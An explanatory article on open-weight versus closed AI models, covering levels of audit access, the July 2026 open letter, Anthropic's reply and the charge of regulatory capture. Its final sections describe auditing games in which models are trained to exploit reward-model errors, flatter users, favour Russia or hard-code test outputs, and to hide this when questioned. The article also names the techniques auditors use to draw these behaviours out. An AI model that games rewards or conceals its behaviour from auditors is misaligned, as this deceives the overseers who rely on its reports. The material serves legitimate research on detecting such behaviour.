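# Open-weight and closed-weight AI models: does compulsory openness help safety auditing, and does it harm competition?

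## What auditors can see in open and closed models

Developers of large AI models decide how much of each model to share. Anthropic keeps its Claude models on servers it controls and lets customers send requests to them, while DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes models that anyone can download and run. Some people want the law to require publication so that outsiders can look inside a model and check whether it is safe. Others object that publication also helps rivals and attackers, and that nobody can undo it. Much of this dispute depends on what a safety audit requires. In a safety audit, auditors examine a model for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour and check its developer's claims about it. The amount of access they have varies widely.

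### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which together determine how it behaves. A toy model that judges film reviews could count the praising words and the complaining words, multiply the first count by a weight of 2 and the second by a weight of −3, and add the results. It rates a review favourable if the total is above zero. A review with five praising words and two complaining words scores 10 − 6 = 4, so the model rates it favourable.

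The weights here are 2 and −3, and they stay the same for every review. The 10 and the −6 are activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input, so they vary between reviews. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour. Fine-tuning the toy model on restaurant reviews, where complaints matter more, might move the −3 to −6. The same review would then score 10 − 12 = −2, and the verdict would flip. Auditors also use gradients, which measure how much the output changes when one number changes slightly. In the original toy model, each extra complaint lowers the score by 3, so anyone who knows the gradient can tell how to alter a review to change the verdict.

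Large language models have billions or trillions of weights, and nobody can tell what a single weight means by looking at it. Having the weights is therefore only the first step in an inspection.

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and other people use the model through an app or a programming interface (API). With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them, usually without the training data. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven steps from a model that no outsider can access to one that anyone may use, study and change without restriction. It puts Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 at the open-weight step. People often call such models "open source", which overstates their openness because the training data and training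 code are missing. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists OLMo, Pythia and SmolLM as models that also come with data and code. As *Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out, someone who has only the weights cannot rebuild the model on a different mixture of data to see what changes.

In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma reject the single scale and treat each component as open or closed to its own degree. The components are data, model artifacts (such as weights), source code, documentation, metadata and infrastructure. This view is better for thinking about audits because a developer can publish weights without disclosing the data, or withhold the weights and release its test records.

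### Levels of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) take the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from security and software testing and add two of their own, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Run test sets; search for prompts that cause bad behaviour |
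| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Measure how close the model came to answers it did not give |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the internals, run through the developer's systems | Attack with gradients, study activations, fine-tune |
| White-box | The weights, activations and gradients themselves | All of the above, and copy the model |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, internal test results, help from staff | Check how the developer built and tested the model; aim tests at likely weak points |

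An auditor with black-box access can prove that a fault exists by finding an input that triggers it, but there are far too many possible inputs to rule out faults by trying them all. The auditor also cannot tell whether a chatbot refused a dangerous request because of the model itself or a separate filter. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

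Output probabilities, a common form of grey-box access, show how likely the model was to give other answers as well as the one it gave. In an example from Michaelov and colleagues, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something instead. A researcher testing the model's grasp of the physical world wants to know whether it rates "leaves" (odd but possible) above "water" (impossible), but the model's top answer may be neither. Asking the model for its probabilities does not help, since it has no direct access to them. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now withdrawn, that gave users the full set of probabilities. Developers have a reason to withhold them. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that an evaluator can infer details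 of a model's size and design from its probabilities.

White-box access lets an auditor compute which changes to an input are likely to make a model fail. This is straightforward for images, because a pixel can change by a tiny amount and the gradient gives the direction. Words are discrete, so researchers use approximations, or alter the model's activations directly and look for failures there. Researchers used open models to develop some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are both closed. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the underlying ability often survives, and fine-tuning on a small number of examples can bring it back. An auditor who fine-tunes a model therefore learns what it could do if someone removed its safeguards.

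None of this shows how the developer made the model, so auditors need outside-the-box access to learn that. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used training datasets that found hateful and child-abuse material which earlier checks had missed. Auditors would probably not have found it by querying a finished model. Help from the developer also saves work, since finding fine-tuning settings that work can take weeks or months. Charnock and colleagues count time as a separate part of access. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations, yet the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. An auditor who can see every activation but has only five days may well learn less than one who can only query the model but has two months.

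The labels are less settled than the table suggests. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box access, Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on an auditor's own data as grey-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigations after an incident, "grey-box" means access to logs and prompts but not to the model's internals. Readers therefore learn very little from a report of "grey-box access" unless the auditors list what they could run.

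### Tools for reading the internals

Explainability tools try to show why a model produced an output, often by reading its activations. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes the main families:

- A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect whether they carry a particular piece of information.
- A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features, many of which people can recognise and name.
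- Steering means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs, to push its behaviour in one direction.
- Newer methods train a second model to put activations into words.

*OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a system that traces a model's answer back to its full training data, finding word-for-word matches within moments. Anyone who holds that data can use the system, but published weights alone are no help. A match shows only where the words occur in the data, and the model may have produced them for other reasons.

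Casper and colleagues give an example of what a probe could add. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model panders to its users by answering conservatives and liberals differently. Queries can only produce more examples of its answers. But if a probe cannot distinguish conservative from liberal users based on the model's activations, the model lacks the information it would need to pander. The probe's failure is then stronger evidence against pandering than any number of well-behaved answers.

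The logic is sound, but the favourable case will be rare. A capable model that has just read "as a conservative" will almost certainly carry that fact in its activations, since it needs the fact to follow the conversation. The probe will then detect it, but that doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) notes that probes measure correlation and not causal influence. To learn whether the model uses the information, the auditor has to intervene, for instance by steering. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate tool, did not consistently beat simple baselines at probing tasks. Researchers have begun to test how much such tools help a working auditor, using models with deliberately planted behaviours.

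### The case for starting with queries

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Training data can reveal gaps and biases, but the same data can yield many different models, depending on the settings and the learning method. The training procedure has the same weakness, as does the model's architecture without its weights. Such material can still be useful. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which amplified emotional content, and an early audit of the procedure might have led the company to reconsider. But only the trained model provides evidence about the system that people will use. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every component.

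Queries also expose few trade secrets. The same test works on different models and still works after a model is redesigned. An auditor can run it before release, on situations that have not yet arisen.

Cen and Alur then treat an audit as a statistical test. Let *g(f)* measure how far a model *f* breaks a rule, so that the model complies when *g(f)* ≤ 0. If a hiring tool must select two groups at rates no more than five percentage points apart, *g(f)* is the gap between the two rates minus 0.05. The auditor submits applications, estimates the rates and decides whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn the law's starting presumption. If the law presumes compliance, the auditor bears the burden of proof and the company gains by disclosing as little as it can. If the law presumes a breach, the company has to persuade the auditor and gains by disclosing more. A legislature could therefore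 secure a good deal of access by presuming a breach, without requiring companies to provide it.

Casper and colleagues call black-box access insufficient. Cen and Alur defend it, but they also say that it is not enough for every purpose. For example, an auditor cannot learn about a developer's intentions or working practices from it. The main disagreement is over tailoring audits to individual systems. Cen and Alur want standard audits that scale across many systems, and such audits cannot depend on the internals of each one. For a hiring law that concerns outcomes, their argument is stronger, because auditors can measure selection rates by querying the system.

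Their case is weaker for rare and dangerous behaviour. They write that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, but that holds only if the model behaves the same way when it is being tested. Charnock and colleagues record that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, raised this worry about the low deception rates of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The guarantee also holds only while the model stays the same. OpenAI changed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, and Michaelov and colleagues report that results on one test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60%.

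### What publication bundles together

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders inspect, modify, copy and redistribute the model indefinitely, without anyone's permission.

Casper and colleagues compare levels of access to AI systems across fifteen techniques or operations. Only one of these, copying the system's parameters, separates full white-box access from de facto white-box access. In principle, an auditor can perform every attack, probe and fine-tuning run that is possible on a downloaded model on a model that never leaves the developer's servers. In practice, this requires an interface that is at once flexible, comprehensive and secure, and Casper and colleagues call the design of such interfaces an open area of research.

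Most of the danger also comes from copying. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was downloaded over 3 million times a month. Users of an open-weight model can also switch off external filters and fine-tune away the refusals without the developer seeing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) notes that a developer cannot reverse an open release, whereas it can still open a closed model later.

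Publishing a model's weights gives auditors an independence from the developer that even good inside access does not. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outsiders' access to closed models still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to black-box queries. A developer can refuse a critic, set a short deadline or retire the model before anyone repeats the audit. With published weights, a sceptic can download a copy that won't change and rerun the audit without the developer's permission.

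Different audits require different kinds of access, but none of those discussed here requires the model's weights to be public. Testing for hiring bias requires only querying the model. Searching for hidden behaviour requires inspecting the model and probably fine-tuning it, both of which an auditor can do under supervision. Someone the developer distrusts who wants to replicate a result needs a stable model and a right of access that the developer cannot withdraw. A private copy guarantees that right, and a law might provide it in some other way.

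### Three legal duties and two kinds of harm

A legislature that wants more scrutiny can impose any of three duties on developers. The first, compulsory openness, requires them to publish weights or other components to everyone. The second requires them to disclose information to a regulator, as a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, did with the test results of certain models. The third requires them to give chosen auditors access. Two EU examples are the code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, and the Digital Services Act, which has provisions giving researchers special access to the data and systems of online platforms. People often use arguments for one duty to support another. For example, auditors' need for activations is a reason to give them access, but it supports publication only if auditor access will fail or if wide public access finds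 things a few auditors would miss.

The complaint that openness "harms competition" also has two meanings. It can mean that a developer or a country loses its lead because rivals study, copy or build on its work. Cen and Alur describe this harm when they warn that overly broad access may undermine a company's competitive advantage. The complaint can also mean that the market becomes less competitive, with fewer suppliers, higher prices and more obstacles for newcomers. Tse and colleagues claim that open weights make the market more competitive by lowering barriers to entry and countering the concentration of AI in a few rich firms. They support this claim with citations but no measurements of their own, and their framework comes partly from Z.AI, which releases open-weight models.

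Compulsory openness can easily harm a developer without harming competition. If ten firms host a published model at close to cost, its developer loses customers, but everyone who buys the service pays less. A duty to publish can also harm both if it makes expensive models not worth training, because the leading developer then loses its lead and the market loses a supplier. National leads complicate this further, because a government may want its own companies to stay ahead for military reasons even where customers would gain if foreign rivals caught up.

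## The July 2026 open letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026 American AI companies argued publicly over these questions. Moonshot AI, a developer in Beijing, had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, and parts of the Trump administration wanted to restrict Chinese models. *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) describes two earlier attempts. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, which would in effect have stopped American companies from using their models without a licence. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared harm to innovation blocked both plans, but some of them had since left the government.

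On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter against restrictions. The launch copy, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, the French developer Mistral and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although they offer mostly closed models, as Axios noted in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. PPC Land reported 77 signatories in *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number at 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft, which hosts the letter on its site, reported more than 270 a day later. Anthropic had still not signed, nor had Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the Chinese developers whose models had set off the argument.

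### What the signatories claim

On safety, the signatories first argue that when anyone can download a model, a broad community can examine its behaviour, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They cite open-source software as a precedent, saying it showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". Programmers anywhere can read and repair such software, and it now supports most of the internet.

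Open-source software is a weaker precedent for open-weight models than it looks. A programmer can often trace a fault in source code to the line responsible, but nobody can find a fault by reading a model's billions of weights. Software users also have a reason to install fixes, because running a faulty old version mostly endangers them. But someone who wants a model's help with malware has every reason to keep using the old copy after a safer version is released.

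The signatories also say that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". A thief who steals a closed model's weights gets what a publisher would have given to everyone. The possibility of theft therefore narrows the security advantage of closed models, but it does not by itself make publication safer. The signatories could reply that after a theft the attacker has the model and most defenders don't, which is a fair point if defenders need that particular model.

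Undetected failure matters more for auditing. An outsider who can only query a closed model may well miss a fault, for the reasons Casper and colleagues gave. But the signatories compare only a closed model that outsiders cannot inspect with an open one that everyone can. They leave out confidential access, in which named auditors examine the internals under secrecy and security rules. Their argument on this point supports better inspection of closed models at least as much as it supports publication.

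They also warn that a few closed models create "single points of failure". Something like this had happened in June, when US export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks after a dispute over a security vulnerability, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Customers who had built products on those models had to wait or switch, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working whatever happened to its developer.

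On cybersecurity, the signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. Nvidia made a similar argument three days later when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which wants regulators to treat open models as defensive assets. Nvidia could point to the July breach of Hugging Face, after which commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs and Hugging Face used open models instead. The example shows that defenders need a capable model that will analyse attack data when asked. A closed developer could meet part of that need by lifting refusals for vetted defenders, but this would not help those who cannot send sensitive logs to another company.

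The economic claims are simpler. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on a published model without training one or paying the price of a leading closed model for every task. Several firms can host and adapt the same model, which creates competition in cloud services, chips and applications as well as among developers. Customers can keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, as saying that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" on an industry in which every company spends heavily on AI. *US v China* (TechCentral.ie) reports that a separate group of 179 start-ups also wrote to the administration, calling restrictions on foreign models a "tax on intelligence".

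The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They write that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reject prohibition and ask instead for protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms".

### Permission to publish

The signatories want policymakers to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They do not ask for compulsory openness anywhere in the letter, and Willison reads it as a case against a ban. A law that let each developer choose whether to publish its weights would give the signatories everything they ask for on open models.

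Many of the signatories would have reason to oppose a duty to publish. Google and OpenAI rely largely on closed models, and companies such as Palantir, Zoom and Spotify keep much of their software proprietary. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote when sharing the letter that the world needs both open and closed leading models. Anyone who uses the letter's argument about inspection to support compulsory openness is drawing a conclusion that its signatories did not.

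The signatories seem to have got much of what they asked for. Senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with Chinese makers of open models, but backed off after the industry protested, according to a *New York Times* account relayed in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. In August the White House completed a framework under which companies may voluntarily submit closed models for government review. One provision states that nothing in the framework should count as restricting open models after release, as Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

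### What Amodei accepts and disputes

Anthropic's absence from the list had drawn accusations that it was using safety to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 27 July in an Anthropic post, *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them.

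Amodei objects to a ban because he thinks it would do little about either of his two fears. The greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. Whether that AI has open weights hardly matters, since the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives to its army. The lesser fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave badly. Open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones in this respect, because developers struggle to apply guardrails or monitor use, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. But stopping American businesses from using them would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

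Instead of a ban, Amodei wants tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs), and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The table compares the post with the letter.

| The signatories' claim | Amodei's position |
|---|---|
| Open weights widen access to AI | Accepts |
| Open weights strengthen competition | Accepts, "at least for some use cases" |
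| Open weights give customers more control | Accepts |
| Targeted legal and commercial measures should deal with unlawful distillation | Accepts |
| Developers lose control of weights once they release them | Accepts, and treats it as a central reason for testing first |
| Prohibiting open weights is the wrong response | Accepts, for open-weight models as a category |
| Openness helps people develop safeguards | Disputes that it necessarily does; finds the opposite at least as likely |
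| Broad access helps defenders | Disputes that it necessarily helps them more than attackers |
| Closed models can fail without outsiders noticing | Gives no direct answer, but wants mandatory tests for closed models too |

Amodei argues against stronger versions of the two disputed claims than the signatories wrote. They say that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety and that it "allows" a broad community to build safeguards; the word "necessarily" is Amodei's. The two sides also have different threats in mind. Nearly everything the signatories write about defence concerns cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it quickly. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic-level virus, while defence takes years even in the best case. Amodei's example of the best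 case is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. Both sides could be right about their own example, in which case a single rule for open weights would suit one of the two threats badly.

The deeper disagreement between the signatories and Amodei is about when evidence is needed. The signatories want protections to follow demonstrated harm, while Amodei wants models tested before release to find out whether they are dangerous and whether anyone can reduce the danger. Waiting for harm is often tolerable with a closed model, since the developer can change it or shut it off, but with an open model it means gambling that the first serious harm will be small. Amodei has the better argument on this point, and the signatories' concession about control supports it.

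However, Amodei does not say in the post what should happen to a model that fails. If the developer may release it anyway, the test only provides information; otherwise, the law forbids the release of some open-weight models, even though it bans no category. Open models would probably fail more often under identical standards, because a closed developer can pass by adding filters and monitoring that users of downloaded weights can remove. Amodei also admits that effective testing would have to be global and include China. A purely American rule would restrict American publishers while Kimi K3 remained available to download.

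The July post also did not settle who should do the testing or what they should see. In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that would include testing, auditing and "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic says it has begun working with such evaluators. This partly answers the complaint that outsiders cannot see when closed models fail, without requiring developers to publish weights. It depends on evaluators being able to report unwelcome findings about the company that gives them access.

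### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to serve themselves, for instance by supporting rules they can afford to follow but their rivals cannot. David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to the White House on AI, has accused Anthropic of it for some time. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that in October 2025 Sacks blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Days before the open letter, Sacks widened the charge to "the leading closed labs", which he said "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

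Some reporting supports this. One unnamed source told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. The *New York Times*, as cited by The Decoder, reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic cited national security to push for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Neither report flatly contradicts Amodei. The Axios source named no company, and a company can seek restrictions on Chinese competitors without seeking a ban on open weights. Amodei openly supports two such restrictions, on chips and distillation. Still, a company could truthfully make the same denial while lobbying for measures that would leave American customers with fewer open models.

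Amodei replied more fully in August, after Sacks and the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, usually by exempting companies below some level of revenue or training cost. The record at least partly supports this. According to PPC Land, Anthropic's transparency proposal of July 2025 applied to developers with over $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research and capital spending. In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a bill that would have required independent testing every six months and let the state's attorney general sue developers, while OpenAI endorsed a weaker version. Anthropic's support for the stricter bill suggests that it was not trying only to burden its rivals.

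The exemptions protect a ten-person start-up but do much less for the competitors that worry Anthropic's investors, the large developers of open models nearly as good as its own. Those models would fall under the rules because they are capable. Sacks's version of the charge fits this case best, and Amodei's exemptions do not answer it. The charge could be answered with evidence that the tests measure real danger, so that an open model that is safe to release would pass.

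Sacks also predicted long queues for approval under what he called "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers and vehicles, and said that China would not bind itself in the same way. Kahn disagrees. Food-safety rules probably favour large restaurant chains, Kahn writes, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it shows less about an industry in which a single product is very expensive to develop and a few companies lead. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, takes a position between the two. It considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but says that restricting access may favour large AI companies and would not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers.

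### Who gains from each position

Amodei's remark that open models cost nothing except computing power also explains much of the letter's support, because Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power. Every widely used open model creates demand for chips and rented servers, whoever trained it. Nvidia also has a longer-term interest in open models. Forlini points out that OpenAI and Anthropic want to design their own chips and depend less on Nvidia, so the many smaller companies that run open models could become its main customers. Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, gains from cheaper ones.

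OpenAI and Anthropic have the opposite interest. Both charge for access to models that only they hold, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. If open models turned AI into a commodity, their margins would shrink. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and noted that closed labs stand to benefit from scrutiny of open ones. OpenAI then signed the letter. It had told Axios that Chinese progress was no argument against openness, so signing was not quite a reversal. Forlini suggests OpenAI had another motive for signing, a fear of the government deciding which models companies may offer. OpenAI had worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, shortly after the administration forced Anthropic's models off the market.

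Developers had combined commercial and safety arguments before. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and methods from the technical report, citing both competition and safety. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in an essay accompanying Llama 3.1 that open models would be safer because more people could scrutinise them. He added that Meta, unlike closed developers, did not depend on selling access to its models.

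In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Yoav Artzi (2026), a computer scientist at Cornell University, finds the whole debate opportunistic. The essay criticizes both camps, as well as academics, whose research (Artzi's included) depends on open models. Artzi discloses a job at Google DeepMind and deliberately leaves Google out of the discussion, but the essay's criticisms hold up whether or not the author is neutral. Artzi grants the closed side that imperfect safeguards can still be worth having, just as locking a pistol in a cabinet is better than leaving it on the table, and that someone can be held liable when a closed model does damage. Artzi also grants the open side that a variety of models may spread power more widely and that models on people's own devices can protect their privacy.

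Artzi thinks both sides avoid the question of who pays for open models. Volunteers can write open-source software with little money, but training a large model takes expensive hardware and energy. If the accusations of distillation are true, closed developers have been covering part of the cost of open models. Funding under Chinese industrial policy may cover another part, although Artzi stresses that outsiders can only guess how much. The letter's signatories ask for public investment in computing access and shared datasets, which would help researchers and start-ups but would not obviously pay for a succession of models at the level of Kimi K3.

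### Claims that evidence can test

None of these interests makes an argument false. Nvidia would profit from open models whether or not they helped defenders, and Anthropic would profit from restrictions whether or not released weights were dangerous. Several of the disputed claims are open to test:

- **Auditors who can use a model's internals find faults that queries miss.** Researchers can plant a fault in a model, give teams different levels of access and count which teams find it. If teams with queries alone do as well, the signatories' case for inspection loses most of its force.
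- **The public finds faults that chosen auditors would not.** Good evidence would be a discovery in a published model by someone whom no developer would have invited, or one that took far more people than any audit employs.
- **Closed models fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.** Real incidents show who noticed the failure first, and how much the developer had to hand over before anyone else could explain it.
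- **Releasing weights helps defenders more than attackers.** The answer depends on how cheaply attackers can remove a released model's safeguards, and on what defenders can do with it that a closed model would refuse or that they could not safely send to another company. It may differ between cybersecurity and biology.
- **Open release lowers prices without discouraging investment.** Prices can move within days of a release. Whether developers go on paying for expensive models when rivals can copy or host them for little takes years to observe, so economists have had to model it.

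## Tests of auditors on models with planted behaviours

When auditors find nothing wrong with a commercial model, nobody knows whether the model is sound or the auditors missed something. To test auditors, researchers fine-tune a model to have a particular flaw, train it not to admit the flaw, and give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. Because the researchers know the answer, they can score the auditors, and they can measure how much each kind of access helps by varying what the auditors may use. They call the test an auditing game and the altered model a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

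### The 2025 auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Language models are often trained to give answers that a separate reward model scores highly. Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting mistakes in the scoring. They first had it read invented documents describing 52 such mistakes, including giving higher scores to answers that recommend films, and then trained it to exploit many of them without revealing that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. When a user asked why an explanation of photosynthesis had ended with a list of documentaries, the rebuilt model called them "valuable suggestions" and didn't mention its training.

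Four teams investigated the original model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find the objective. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, this result alone can't show which mattered, so it doesn't prove that auditors need to see inside a model.

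Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes a later test in which an AI agent replayed the auditing game with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data. An agent working alone found the planted objective in 13% of attempts, and groups of agents that pooled their findings found it in 42%. Anthropic concluded that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning.

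Marks and colleagues had also trained their sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that rewrites activations as recognisable features, on the invented documents, so it was probably well suited to finding what they had planted. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues tried a standard autoencoder on the rebuilt model. They found one feature that became active when the model exploited a scoring mistake, but it also responded to chemistry and other technical text, and they were unsure whether it would have led an auditor to the objective.

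The game is therefore stronger evidence for giving auditors both weights and training data than for giving them weights alone, and most open-weight releases leave the data out. It probably also exaggerates how useful the data would be, because the invented documents stated the flaw outright, and real training data will rarely describe the model's flaws.

Marks and colleagues also got some relevant information by querying the original model. It appeared in 1.2% of samples when they made the model write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a third-person account of an assistant behaving oddly. Both techniques produced almost no relevant information from the rebuilt model.

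### How AuditBench works

One model and four teams are too few to give reliable success rates, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems by building 56 models and having an AI agent audit them. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to act as a fictitious assistant with one of 14 behaviours. One assistant flatters every user. Another gives Anthropic researchers only praise but treats everyone else normally. Others quietly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, or hard-code the expected test outputs when a programming problem is impossible.

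Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript training used 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. Document training used 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the assistant had shown the behaviour. They report that many of the resulting models confessed when questioned, on about 9% of prompts for transcript-trained models and 51% for document-trained ones.

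They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The milder method gave a model examples of answers that didn't reveal its behaviour. The stronger method, KTO, also gave it confessions as examples to avoid, and cut the confession rates to about 1% and 2%. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It audited each target 16 times with each of 13 toolkits, over 11,000 audits in all. The first toolkit was plain chat, which let the agent write the target's standing instructions, send it messages and hold long conversations with it. The other twelve each added one tool. In each audit, the agent produced 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then submitted ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any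 guess was right.

Three of the added black-box tools work because a language model continues whatever text it receives. With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. With user sampling, the model writes the user's message instead of the assistant's. With text completion, the auditor gives the model raw text to continue, without the chat format. Sheshadri and colleagues also built a "scaffolded" version of each tool, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, runs them all and returns the results. A fourth black-box tool supplied transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that tests models in set scenarios.

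| Toolkit | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, run by the agent itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

### What the white-box tools added

The remaining five toolkits gave the agent information from inside the model, or changed the model's activations as it ran.

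| White-box tool | What the agent received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty steering | A second answer, generated after adding the difference between activations for honest and deceptive replies | Harmful: 22.3% overall |
| Prefill steering | The same, but using the difference between prefills that draw out confessions and neutral ones | Beat plain chat on 8 of 14 behaviours in the easiest group |
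| Sparse autoencoder | The features most active while the model read 50 general prompts | Little benefit |
| Logit lens | The words that the model favoured partway through its computation, where these differed most from its final choice | Little benefit |
| Activation oracle | Descriptions in plain words, from a second model trained to interpret activations | Beat plain chat on 8 of 14 behaviours in the easiest group |

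The document-trained models with the milder concealment were the easiest to audit, and the five tools raised average success on them from 40.2% to 46.9%. On transcript-trained models with the same concealment, success was near 34% with or without the tools. Among models that had gone through KTO, adding a white-box tool lowered success by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on transcript-trained ones.

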